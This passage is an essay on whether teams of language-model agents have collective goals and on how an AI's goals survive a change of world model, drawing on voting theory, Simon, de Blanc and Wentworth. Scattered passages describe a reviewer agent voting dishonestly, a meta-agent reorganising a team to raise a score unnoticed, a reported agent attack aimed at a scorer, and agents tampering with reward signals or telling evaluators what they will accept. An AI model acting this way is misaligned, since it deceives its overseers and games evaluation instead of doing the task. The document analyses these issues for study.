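MANTA's audit seems to help the teams pursue a goal that their prompts had already given them, rather than taking the benchmark's place as the goal. Changing the list of warning signs would change how MANTA reorganises its teams. But if a clean audit were the goal, a wrong answer with a clean record would be a complete success, whereas the agents are prompted to give the best answer that the evidence supports. When Huang and colleagues switched off the repairs, the teams still tried to answer the questions, but their average success rate on four of the benchmarks fell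 from 71.7 to 60.8 percent. Some of the drop may have come from losing the extra round of work, and Huang and colleagues suggest a future comparison in which an unrepaired team gets the same budget.

The playbook brings back a form of selection, because the results of earlier runs influence the design of later teams. One of its lessons recommends voting for reasoning tasks without tools, because all 35 such runs with three or four voters were clean and all six with a single agent raised flags. Over many runs, a rule like this could come to favour teams that agree easily, whether or not they are right. So far, the playbook's standard has stayed fairly close to correctness. Runs that met its definition of a good example were correct 85.8 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for all runs.

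The benchmark may also influence later versions of MANTA through its designers. Two of the warning signs, failing tool calls and information lost when messages are shortened, were not associated with wrong answers, so Huang and colleagues suggest giving them less weight in future. If they do, benchmark results will have changed the audit and, through it, how the teams reorganise, even though no part of the running system ever receives a score.

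## A goal that no single part holds

If the goal lies in how the parts work together, an engineer could read the prompts, the meta-agent's objective and the evaluator's score and still not find it. A team can literally have such a goal only if its attitudes can differ from its members' in some definite way. Philosophers of group agency use a standard example with three voters to show how this happens.

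### Three reviewers and one patch

Suppose the meta-agent produces a version D of the repair team, in which three reviewers examine each patch. All three accept the rule that a patch should ship only if it passes the tests and meets the specification. They judge one patch as follows:

| | Do the tests pass? | Is the specification met? | Should the patch ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
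| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The reviewers might disagree about the tests because one test failed at first and passed when the tester reran it, and about the specification because it never mentions the time-zone setting. Each reviewer's views are consistent, but if the team adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that the patch meets both conditions for shipping and that it should not ship.

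Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The team can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two conditions and deriving the decision from the results (the premise-centred procedure), in which case the patch ships. It can also vote only on whether to ship (the conclusion-centred procedure), in which case the patch doesn't ship.

The premise-centred procedure is sometimes the stricter one. Pettit's essay *Groups with Minds of Their Own* describes three judges who must grant a retrial if the earlier court used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Two of the three favour a retrial, so the conclusion-centred procedure leads to one. The premise-centred procedure does not, because each ground for a retrial has only one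 vote.

The company could easily overlook the difference between the two procedures if it tried them on only a few ordinary bugs. Each reviewer can answer the two questions about a patch in four ways, so three reviewers can answer in 64 ways. The procedures disagree in only six of these, all rearrangements of the pattern in the table.

### What List and Pettit infer

Replacing the majority rule with some other threshold would not help. Suppose the team gives every reviewer equal weight and treats all propositions alike, so that its view on a proposition depends only on how many reviewers accept it. In the table, exactly two reviewers accept each of these propositions:

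- The tests pass.
- The specification is met.
- The patch should not ship.

If two supporters are enough, the team accepts all three and contradicts the shipping rule. If two are not enough, the team rejects all three and so ships a patch that it believes has failed on both counts. List and Pettit proved more generally that no procedure can handle every combination of consistent individual judgements, give everyone equal weight, treat every proposition the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

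A group that needs to be consistent must therefore give up one of the other requirements. The premise-centred procedure gives up treating every proposition in the same way. The reviewers vote on the two conditions but not on shipping, so the group's view about shipping no longer depends only on its members' views about shipping. The team ships a patch that two of its three reviewers would have held back, and anyone who predicted the team's decision by asking each reviewer "should this ship?" would be wrong.

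List and Pettit infer that a group can have attitudes of its own, even though it consists only of its members and their organisation. The group's judgement on one proposition depends on its members' judgements on all the propositions together, not just that one.

Consistency matters to a team of language models because later agents often know only what earlier ones wrote in a shared log. If the log of version D records that the tests pass, that the specification is met and that the patch must not ship, the next coder cannot tell what to change. The premise-centred procedure leaves a log that another agent can act on.

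### Is the group's view only the designer's rule?

An engineer might object that "the team's view" is just a name for the output of whichever voting rule the designer picked. Under one rule the team's view is that the patch should ship, and under the other it isn't. The reviewers' judgements are the same in both cases, so only the designer's choice differs.

This is true, but it doesn't show that the group's view is unreal. The designer chose a rule for handling patches in general and may never have seen this patch. Anyone who raises the objection also accepts that changing the rule changes which patches ship while every reviewer's judgement stays the same. The rule is therefore part of what carries the team's goal, by the definition of a carrier, whoever chose it. In a system that redesigns itself, perhaps nobody chose the rule for its effect on cases like this. A meta-agent might switch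 from one procedure to the other because the second did slightly better on a hundred old bugs, none of which produced the pattern in the table.

The objection has more force against the claim that the dilemma reveals a group *goal*. All three reviewers, like the team, want to ship only patches that meet both conditions, but most of them don't share the team's belief that this patch does. For the team's aims to differ from its members' aims, the reviewers would have to vote on what to aim for. They might vote on whether the time-zone setting is worth keeping, whether keeping it is feasible, and whether the team should therefore keep it. The same pattern of votes would then commit the team to keeping a setting that most of its members would drop.

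Members may also vote dishonestly. Reviewer 2 doesn't want the patch to ship. Under the premise-centred procedure, it can block the patch by reporting that the tests fail, even though it doesn't believe this. Only one member then votes that the tests pass, so the patch doesn't ship. Someone who looked only at the group's attitudes would conclude that the team doubted that the tests passed, when one member had manipulated the vote. To explain the result, we have to look at that reviewer's aim.

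*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* looks for evidence of a group mind in the rulings of the US Supreme Court. When the Court faces a discursive dilemma, it may state a premise that only a minority of its members support. If the Court has a mind of its own, later cases should give that premise as much weight as reasoning that a majority supported. If they give it less, the Court's attitudes look like those of its members. The study found no discontinuity between the Court's attitudes and those of its members, which counts against a separate group mind.

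The result might not carry over to the repair team. Lawyers can read how each judge voted, but a coder that sees only "specification met" in the log can't give less weight to an entry that passed by a narrow vote. The company could test this by showing the vote counts to some coders and not to others.

### Five countries that vote

Another way to answer the engineer is to ask whether treating the group as one agent helps to predict what it does. Jørgensen and colleagues tried this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, where each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

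*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* are numbers that vary from citizen to citizen. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home, because it comes with production, but the benefit eventually declines, and everyone suffers from the total.

The experimenters then reduced the citizens' taste for pollution by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed how the votes would settle. In the detailed model, every citizen is a player. In the simple model, each country is a single agent with a utility of the same form, *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². Such a country would choose

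*q* = *A*/2*B* − (*D*/*B*)*Q*,

so it pollutes less when the rest of the world pollutes more. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues tested it on 500 new examples, and compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before the change.

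The simulation was run with three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their whole utility function, and the country picks the level that gives the highest total utility. The rule also moves money between citizens to discourage them from exaggerating how much they care. In the standard version, a citizen whose report changes the outcome pays an amount equal to the others' total loss in utility from that change. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle one of the levels its citizens want. Under the random dictator rule, it adopts the level wanted by one citizen drawn at random.

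| | VCG | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline error | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Error when each country is one agent | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Improvement on the baseline | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

The VCG result was close to guaranteed. The sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form that the simple model assumes, so a country under VCG behaves like one agent, and the remaining error comes from the network's estimates. The median result is more informative because the median rule doesn't add up utilities, yet the countries still behaved much as if each had a single set of preferences.

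Under the random dictator rule, a country's preferences on any one occasion are definite, but they are those of one citizen, chosen at random each time. Treating the country as an agent predicted its behaviour worse than assuming that nothing had changed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simple model gives a single prediction for each country, which cannot match a random draw. Jørgensen and colleagues say the result shows how hard it is to learn the translation for this rule.

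All three simulations used the same population, so the difference in how much the countries resembled agents came from the voting rule. By analogy, a repair team that shipped a randomly chosen coder's patch might have no stable goal of its own, even if each coder had one.

A majority vote between patches, as in version C, could be worse than the median result suggests. Pollution levels lie on a single scale, which gives the citizens' wishes a middle. Patches may not. Suppose the three coders rank patches X, Y and Z in these orders:

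- X, Y, Z
- Y, Z, X
- Z, X, Y

Two of the three agents prefer patch X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If the team votes on two patches at a time, its preferences form a cycle, and no utility function fits them. Which patch ships then depends on the order of the votes, which a meta-agent could change without editing any role prompt.

### A shared aim is not enough

It is tempting to think that agents with the same goal automatically make up one larger agent with that goal. Jørgensen and colleagues give a counterexample. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive the same utility:

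| | Second agent chooses 0 | Second agent chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First agent chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose two coders must each use either an old date library or a new one. The program works only if they use the same library, and it works better with the new one.

A single agent in control of both choices would pick 1 for both and get 2. But if each agent makes the best response to the other's choice, the pair can also settle on 0 and 0. Neither agent can do better by switching alone, because that would lower the utility from 1 to 0. The detailed model therefore has two stable outcomes while the one-agent model has one, so the one-agent model fails as an abstraction.

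The result changes if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Each then picks 1, and the pair behaves exactly like one agent. Whether the two coders form a collective agent therefore depends on what each assumes about the other, as well as on their goals. The actor and critic from earlier are the reverse case, since they act together to maximise a reward that neither has as its utility.

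In July 2026, OpenAI agents were involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. Each agent could have such a motive separately, so even if they all had it, more evidence would be needed to call it the group's goal.

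### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for signs that a group of language models had become more than a collection of individuals. He used a guessing game that other researchers had designed for people. In every round, each of ten agents names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents can't talk to one another, don't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

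The game is hard for agents that all think alike. If ten agents always name the same number, their sum is always a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 253. They overshoot, all correct by the same amount, and then undershoot. To hit the target, some have to name higher numbers than others. Groups of people manage this by falling into different roles, in which some react strongly to the feedback and others barely change their numbers.

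Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explains the game and recommends starting from the midpoint of the remaining range.
- The persona prompt adds a short biography, such as that of a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- The third prompt keeps the persona and also asks the agent to consider what the others might guess, what roles they might be playing, and how to complement them.

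All three prompts tell the agent that its goal is to help the group's sum match the mystery number.

To compare the groups, Riedl measured synergy, which is information that several things provide only together. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a lamp lights up if the coins match. You would need to see both coins to have any better than even odds of predicting whether the lamp is lit. One of Riedl's measures estimates how much information about two agents' next guesses comes only from considering both of their current guesses together.

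Another measure concerns the group as a whole. Let *V*ₜ be the group's error in round *t*, meaning the sum minus the target, and let *X*ₖ,ₜ be agent *k*'s guess, measured from an equal share of the target. (With a target of 253, an equal share is 25.3, so a guess of 27 counts as +1.7.) The score is

*I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score is positive when the group's current error predicts its next error better than all the separate agents' predictions added together. If several agents carry the same information, the sum counts it several times, so the score can be negative even in a group that has some synergy.

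A third measure calculates, for three agents at a time, how well their guesses together predict the group's next error. Riedl uses it as a sign that the agents' behaviour is aligned with the outcome of the game.

Short runs of noisy data can easily show synergy by chance, so Riedl compared each game with shuffled versions of itself. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any lasting difference between them. Another rearranges the rounds, which disrupts how the agents adjust to one another over time. He also removed trends from the data, since agents that are all closing in on a number will look coordinated. As a further baseline, he simulated agents that follow the midpoint strategy mechanically and ignore the other agents.

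| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Group-level score above zero | *p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | *p* = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | *p* = 0.02 |
| Three agents jointly predict the group's next error | *p* = 0.97 | *p* = 0.85 | *p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

(A small *p*-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a result this strong.)

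The evidence for synergy is weakest by the first two measures in the groups asked to think about other agents, yet by the last measure those are the only groups whose members' moves carried information about the result. Riedl interprets this to mean that the plain groups had plenty of interdependence but little of it served the task. The prompt about other agents made the groups more stable, with more distinct roles and better alignment among the agents. The stability came from pairs, however, because adding a third agent to the most informative pair gave almost no further information.

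The evidence for synergy is less secure than one would judge from the smallest *p*-values. Only about 3.5 percent of groups passed the group-level test at the 5 percent level, fewer than expected by chance, so the case for an effect depends on pooling all the groups. The pairwise results also depend on the control. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and removed time trends, the plain and persona groups showed synergy and the third set did not. When he used the mechanical guessers as the baseline, only the third set showed it. He regards the second comparison as stricter because it rules out patterns that agents would produce by following the feedback independently.

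The prompts had no significant effect on how often the GPT-4.1 groups succeeded. Neither synergy nor redundancy (the overlap in the information in the agents' guesses) predicted success by itself, but groups that had both did better (*p* = 0.014). A test of whether the third prompt improved performance by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.053).

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, all now old. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, solved between 5.5 and 14 percent of games, depending on the prompt, and mostly swung between too high and too low. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved between 60 and 75 percent. Qwen3 did nearly as well, but some of its agents got stuck when 8 had been too low and 9 too high. They failed to account for possible changes in the other agents' guesses and reread the instructions in an endless loop. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their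 last guess if they kept reconsidering.

### Coordination or a collective goal

Riedl's measures of synergy provide evidence of coordination, but not of a collective goal. Two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side are closely coupled, but neither wants the result. The plain groups, which had strong interdependence but weak alignment, may have been doing something similar. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy, which also arises in very simple systems.

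The better evidence that these groups had a goal is that many of them hit the target. Riedl drew a new number for each game, and the successful groups steered their sum towards it, though no agent could see or control the sum. If someone secretly moved the target mid-game, the feedback would change and a capable group would presumably steer towards the new number. By the test described earlier, a system with the goal of matching the number behaves this way.

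But this goal was also in every agent's prompt, so the experiment can't show a goal that only the group has. The pattern between the agents was how the group reached a number such as 253. To test for such a goal, an experimenter could give each agent a private aim that never mentions the group's sum, then check whether the sum still follows a moving target. The actor and critic would pass such a test, but nobody seems to have tried it with Riedl's game.

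The difference between the conditions still matters for a system that rewrites its own prompts. The sentence stating the goal was the same in every condition, but a few lines about personas and other players changed how the agents depended on one another. The specific personas made no detectable difference. A meta-agent could make such a change to try to raise the score without detecting that it had reorganised the group.

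### Goals as constraints on roles

The economist Herbert Simon, who also helped found artificial intelligence, had a less demanding account of how a group can have a goal that no member holds. His 1964 article "On the Concept of Organizational Goal" begins with a dilemma. Speaking of a firm's goal seems to treat the firm as a person, but if we speak only of its members' goals, we can't explain why a salaried clerk with no interest in shipping costs spends all day reducing them.

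Simon resolved this by looking at how people make decisions. A decision usually has to satisfy a list of requirements, and he thought it more accurate to call the entire list the goal than to pick out one item. His example was the problem of finding the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient. The diet has to meet both the cost and the nutrient requirements, though we naturally call saving money the goal and the nutrients constraints. Someone else could fix the budget and look for the most nourishing diet it will buy.

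The repair team's task prompt has the same form. "Fix the bug without changing the public interface" makes the repair sound like the goal and the interface like a restriction on it. We could equally well say that the company wants a program with a certain interface and without a certain bug. In Simon's terms, a team that drops the interface requirement has changed its goal, even if it repairs every bug it receives.

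In an organisation, these requirements come with the job. Simonsen's *Simon, Administrative Behavior* summarises the distinction Simon draws in his best-known book between the factual premises of a decision and its value premises. The value premises include goals and the constraints that law and morality impose. Simon's example is the foreman of a park, who chooses between cutting grass, planting and mending roads. His factual premises are his budget, his methods and what each job costs. His value premises are standards of appearance, cleanliness and usefulness for recreation, which the legislature and the public have set. He works to these standards even if he took the job for the wages.

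*Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) quotes Simon's definition, from the same book, of an organisation as a pattern of communication and relations that supplies its members with many of their goals. This definition fits language-model agents even better than employees, who also have lives outside the office. A reviewer in version A has only its role prompt, its context and the habits its model acquired in training.

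On this account, no single role has to contain the team's whole goal. The planner works within a time limit, the coder has to repair the crash, the tester requires every test to pass, and the reviewer protects the interface. Simon allowed that people may reasonably use "the organisation's goal" to mean the requirements attached to the top jobs. But those requirements may not include everything that shapes the result. When the meta-agent merged the tester and the reviewer to make version B, it removed one requirement from the team's list, and the requirements at the top of the team did not have to change.

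It also matters which role holds a requirement. Simon distinguished requirements that guide the search for a solution from those used to check it afterwards. If many patches would be acceptable and the team ships the first one that passes, which one ships depends largely on where the coder starts looking. A coder told to preserve the interface will look for repairs that leave it alone. A coder told only to stop the crash may delete the time-zone setting, have the patch rejected, and then restore the setting clumsily, just well enough for the reviewer to accept the patch. Moving the clause from the reviewer's prompt to the coder's would leave Simon's list unchanged but alter the patches that customers receive.

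A sceptic could reply that the goal isn't in the pattern, because each item on the list is in a specific part of the system. If the interface requirement is in the reviewer's prompt, it is the reviewer's goal, and "the team's goal" is shorthand for a set of smaller goals in different places. This seems right for many items, and it makes Simon's view easier to apply than List and Pettit's, because an engineer can go through the roles one by one, alter each requirement and see what changes.

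The reply works less well for the links between the roles. If the reviewer's verdicts go to an unread log, as in the earlier test, an inventory of the role prompts would still include the interface requirement, although it no longer affects what ships. The requirement constrained the team only while the topology let the reviewer block a patch.

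## Goals defined over a picture of the world that later changes

An engineer can find out which role enforces a requirement without determining what the requirement refers to. For example, "the public interface" covers different functions when the repair team's reviewer consults the manual instead of the code. The theory of ontological crises deals with this kind of change in a simpler case, where a single agent's understanding of the world improves.

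In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc treats a goal as a utility function over the states in the agent's ontology (the set of states and objects the agent uses to model its world). If the agent later adopts a more accurate ontology with different states, its utility function has no values for them, and the agent can't compare plans until they have values. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

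His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a particular temperature. In its ontology, the movement of atoms determines the temperature, so the goal is easy to specify. Its builders then give it a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent now has a better model of the region but cannot work out how desirable any state of the region is.

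An agent in this position might stop working. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces the robot's model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics. The utility function is written to take a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it receives the wrong kind of input and crashes the robot. A crash is easy to notice, but the wiki article *Ontological crisis* warns that a change of ontology could also go undetected until something goes wrong.

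Keeping the old ontology forever is no safer. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem of specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it seems to have an unusually crisp definition: carbon atoms each bound to four others. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers a version of this agent that has unlimited computing power but can only model universes made of classical atoms. If it saw evidence of nuclear physics, it would conclude that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms was simulating nuclear physics and controlling its webcam. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, with unknown effects on ours.

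### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc's repair keeps the old utility function and translates the new states. Call the old ontology *O*₀, the new one *O*₁, and the utility function on the old states *U*. He looks for a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. A new state *s* is then worth the old utility one would expect after translating it,

*U*₁(*s*) = Σₜ φ(*t* | *s*) *U*(*t*),

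where *t* ranges over the old states. If φ takes a new state to "warm" with probability 0.7 and to "cold" with probability 0.3, and only warmth has any value, the new state is worth 0.7 times as much as warmth. A programmer could carry out the translation for a whole family of ontologies before switching the agent on, so that no crisis would interrupt its work.

The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc requires it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them state for state, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close to doing so. He expects the structures to be similar because both models describe the same reality.

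To make this exact, he considers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, *A*, gives the probability of each sensor signal in each state. He also introduces a map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it needn't be a true inverse. The agent can then use the old model to simulate the new one:

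1. Translate a new state into old states with φ.
2. Let the old model predict the result of action *x*.
3. Translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹.

The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly, so φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ should be close to *T*₁ˣ. The new model should be able to simulate the old one in the same way. The two models should also agree about the senses, so *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁, and *A*₁φ⁻¹ to *A*₀. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*), which is zero when the distributions *P* and *Q* are equal and grows as *Q* becomes a worse guide to outcomes drawn from *P*. The best pair of maps is the one that minimises

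Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each sensor term, which gives matrices of the wrong shape to multiply. The version here follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

### Four cells become five

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

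The table shows the best map his program found. The last column, which isn't in the paper, applies the same map to an agent whose goal had been to stand in old cell 3.

| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
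| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's goal is still to stand at the right end, as one would hope. The middle cell has no counterpart in the old corridor, so φ divides it between two old cells, which makes the simulation inaccurate. Moving right from the middle cell always leads to cell 4, but a prediction that goes through the old model and back gives cell 4 a probability of only about 0.36 and the right end 0.50. No four-cell corridor can behave exactly like a five-cell one, and minimising the formula gives the closest match. The inaccuracy doesn't harm the agent's planning, because the agent uses the new model to predict the effects of its actions and φ only to assign utilities.

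The last column is harder to interpret. The agent used to value only one cell, and it now gives half value to a cell that wasn't in its old picture of the world. Half value is a reasonable compromise, but it reflects how closely the middle cell resembles two old cells, and nobody decided that this resemblance should be worth half a point.

The right end is an easy goal to translate because the agent can see when it is there. The sensor terms in the formula alone would match the two right ends. De Blanc allows that the agent might instead stand one step short of the right end, though he finds this less plausible. This alternative has some support, because old cell 4 was both the right end and three steps from the left end. In the longer corridor these are different cells, and we can't tell from the number *U* gave to old cell 4 which description the programmer had in mind.

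De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, and the computation becomes unmanageable when there are many. Even in the corridor example, the program started from random maps, improved them in small steps, and settled on different answers in different runs. De Blanc reports the best of ten runs, but an agent that stopped at a worse answer could have ended up with a different goal. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and de Blanc leaves replaced sensors, different time steps and continuous models to others.

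A more basic worry is that the two corridors are far more alike than the classical and quantum pictures of a warm room. The agent in the temperature example needs φ most but has the least reason to expect its models to nearly match.

### Goals about what the agent perceives

An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal concerned only its percepts, the signals it receives through its sensors. A new ontology changes how the agent explains those signals but not which signals it can receive. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, has this kind of goal because it tries to maximise the values in its reward channel.

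De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate the system that produces the signal. Arbital makes the same point with the example of an agent that wants to see pictures of diamonds, which could take control of its webcam and show itself pictures. The proposal also relies on de Blanc's assumption about sensors, since a goal stated in terms of one webcam's output gives no value to signals from a different kind of camera.

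People have goals that go beyond what they perceive. John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), gives the example of paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. You would want your name to be on the plaque, even though you would never find out if the engraver left it off.

Training an agent to care about hidden facts is difficult when its trainers can reward it only for what they observe. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers would also like to know whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that depends only on feedback about the AI's behaviour can't guarantee an AI that reports what it believes,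 even if all the feedback is correct. The AI may instead learn to give whatever answers its evaluators would accept. Such training might still succeed in many cases, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that look inside the AI.

### Whatever the words were tracking

An agent could also use its percepts to identify what it values without valuing the percepts themselves. A reader commenting on Arbital's page argues that if an agent learned what a programmer is from its perceptions, it can repeat the procedure after it learns new physics. The reader thinks the crisis seems serious mainly because the diamond example tempts people to write "carbon atom" directly into a model of the world. Arbital suggests identifying diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. On this view, "carbon atom" referred to nuclei with six protons even before the agent knew about protons, so discovering nuclear physics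 taught the agent more about something it already valued and did not change its goal.

A reply to Wei Dai's post states this more formally. A process *M* turns the world into the agent's picture of it, and a process *V* turns that picture into a judgement of value. The composition *V*(*M*(world)) takes the world itself as input, so the agent's values were about the world all along. This composition has the same form as de Blanc's repair, with the agent's own perception and reasoning in place of φ.

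But the composition also includes the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent has always taken good glass imitations for diamonds. Given a world full of these imitations, *M* produces a picture full of diamonds, and *V* gives that picture a high value. To exclude the glass, someone has to say which of the agent's past identifications were errors, which requires already knowing what "diamond" referred to. Appealing to causes has a similar problem, because a photograph of a diamond is caused by the diamond, but also by the lamp, the camera and the photographer's decision to take it.

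Wentworth asks what, if anything, in the world corresponds to the hidden variables in a person's model, and what "corresponds" means here. Some of these variables correspond to nothing. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, no state of the world satisfies the wish. An AI trying to help will make false predictions if it adopts the person's model, but its own model may not contain the thing the person values.

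Losing one such term may do little harm. Wei Dai thinks losing faith in God is not much of an ontological crisis, because the new picture is the old one with the number of gods set to zero. Most of a believer's other values could stay the same. One reader objects that this depends on how the believer ranked them. If avoiding God's displeasure had absolute priority, then without it every decision would depend on values that had hardly influenced any before.

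A reviewer of Wentworth's post proposes to prevent the crisis by fixing a base model in advance and leaving it vague about how the world works. Every hypothesis the agent considers must include an interpretation map back to the base model, and the agent applies the original reward to the result. This is de Blanc's composition again, except that each hypothesis includes the map from the start. The vagueness lets very different worlds fit the base model, so the agent needn't invent a giant computer to explain nuclear physics. However, the agent can never value a distinction that the base model lacks. The reviewer also leaves open what the agent can be expected to learn when observation can't distinguish between hypotheses.

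### Translation as a further value judgement

An agent that wants diamonds and discovers neutrons has to decide whether a diamond can be made of carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. We may know all about the chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much a smaller frontal cortex or the lack of recursive language matters. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of parts of the brain also decides how to treat beings that have only some of those parts. On this view, a formula such as de Blanc's can't replace the judgement, because adopting the formula means accepting how it classifies every borderline case.

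Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* accepts that translation involves a value judgement and proposes that, by default, if X turns out to consist of Y, one should feel about Y as one felt about X. For example, people who value warmth in the world for its own sake might learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that heat doesn't exist and stop valuing it, or they could value the motion of particles as they used to value heat. Both attitudes are consistent, and someone who fully adopted either would have no reason to change, so Arbital bases the default on what seems sensible to someone who is still undecided.

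The default is less helpful when people had a false theory of what they valued. Suppose they believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and that they valued this fluid. They could look for whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity, but it seems better to start again from the feeling of warmth that led them to the theory. Someone therefore has to judge which parts of the old goal rested on the mistake. People might also have always counted the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as the same valuable thing. Once they learn that the two are different, they might value each separately or lose interest in one of them.

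Wei Dai doubts that people have ever carried out such a translation. He thinks we keep our everyday ontology of selves, other people and ordinary matter, and consult physics only when it improves a particular prediction. This lets us use physics without deciding which movements of particles amount to pain. He expects this habit to fail in a future with many copies of the same mind, or with minds that merge. He also thinks there may be no translation principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness, since evolution did not form our picture of the world for that purpose.

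One reader replied that the problem has too many solutions rather than none. The two positions are compatible, because there may be many consistent ways to extend our values to a world of particles and no principled reason to prefer one. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) counts "value extrapolation" as achieved once a reward can be extended from one context to another. An agent meets that standard whether it includes carbon-14 or excludes it, so the standard gives no reason to prefer either choice.

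The standard examples may also make translation look easier than it is. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) remarks that writers tend to pick crises whose resolution seems fairly obvious to people, and describes one that its author doesn't know how to resolve.

### When one translation is correct

Nearly everyone would agree that the corridor agent should stand at the right end, and that the agent with a temperature goal should still care about temperature. The philosopher W. V. Quine popularized the general reason for doubting that these judgments reflect facts, which is that theories with completely different internal structures can make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when this freedom to choose a different internal structure doesn't matter.

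They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them by different hidden variables. Each person's hidden variable has to account for everything the observations have in common. For Alice's variable Λ, this means that

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ),

so that once Λ is known, neither observation gives any more information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers meets one further condition. It must be possible to work out Λ from either observation alone.

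If Λ can be determined from each observation alone, then the observations have Λ in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must contain Λ. Conversely, suppose Alice's variable is a function of any hidden variable Bob might choose. Bob could choose *X*₁ itself, because *X*₁ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with *X*₂, and he could choose *X*₂ for the same reason. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each observation alone.

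Temperature is one of their examples. When a gas is in equilibrium, every large chunk of it has the same temperature, so one can measure the temperature from any chunk. Given the temperature, the detailed states of separate chunks are independent. A new theory that predicts the chunks equally well must therefore contain the temperature in some form, whether or not it mentions atoms. So de Blanc's own example has a correct translation, at least when the region is in equilibrium. The same reasoning supports Wentworth's earlier remark that even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

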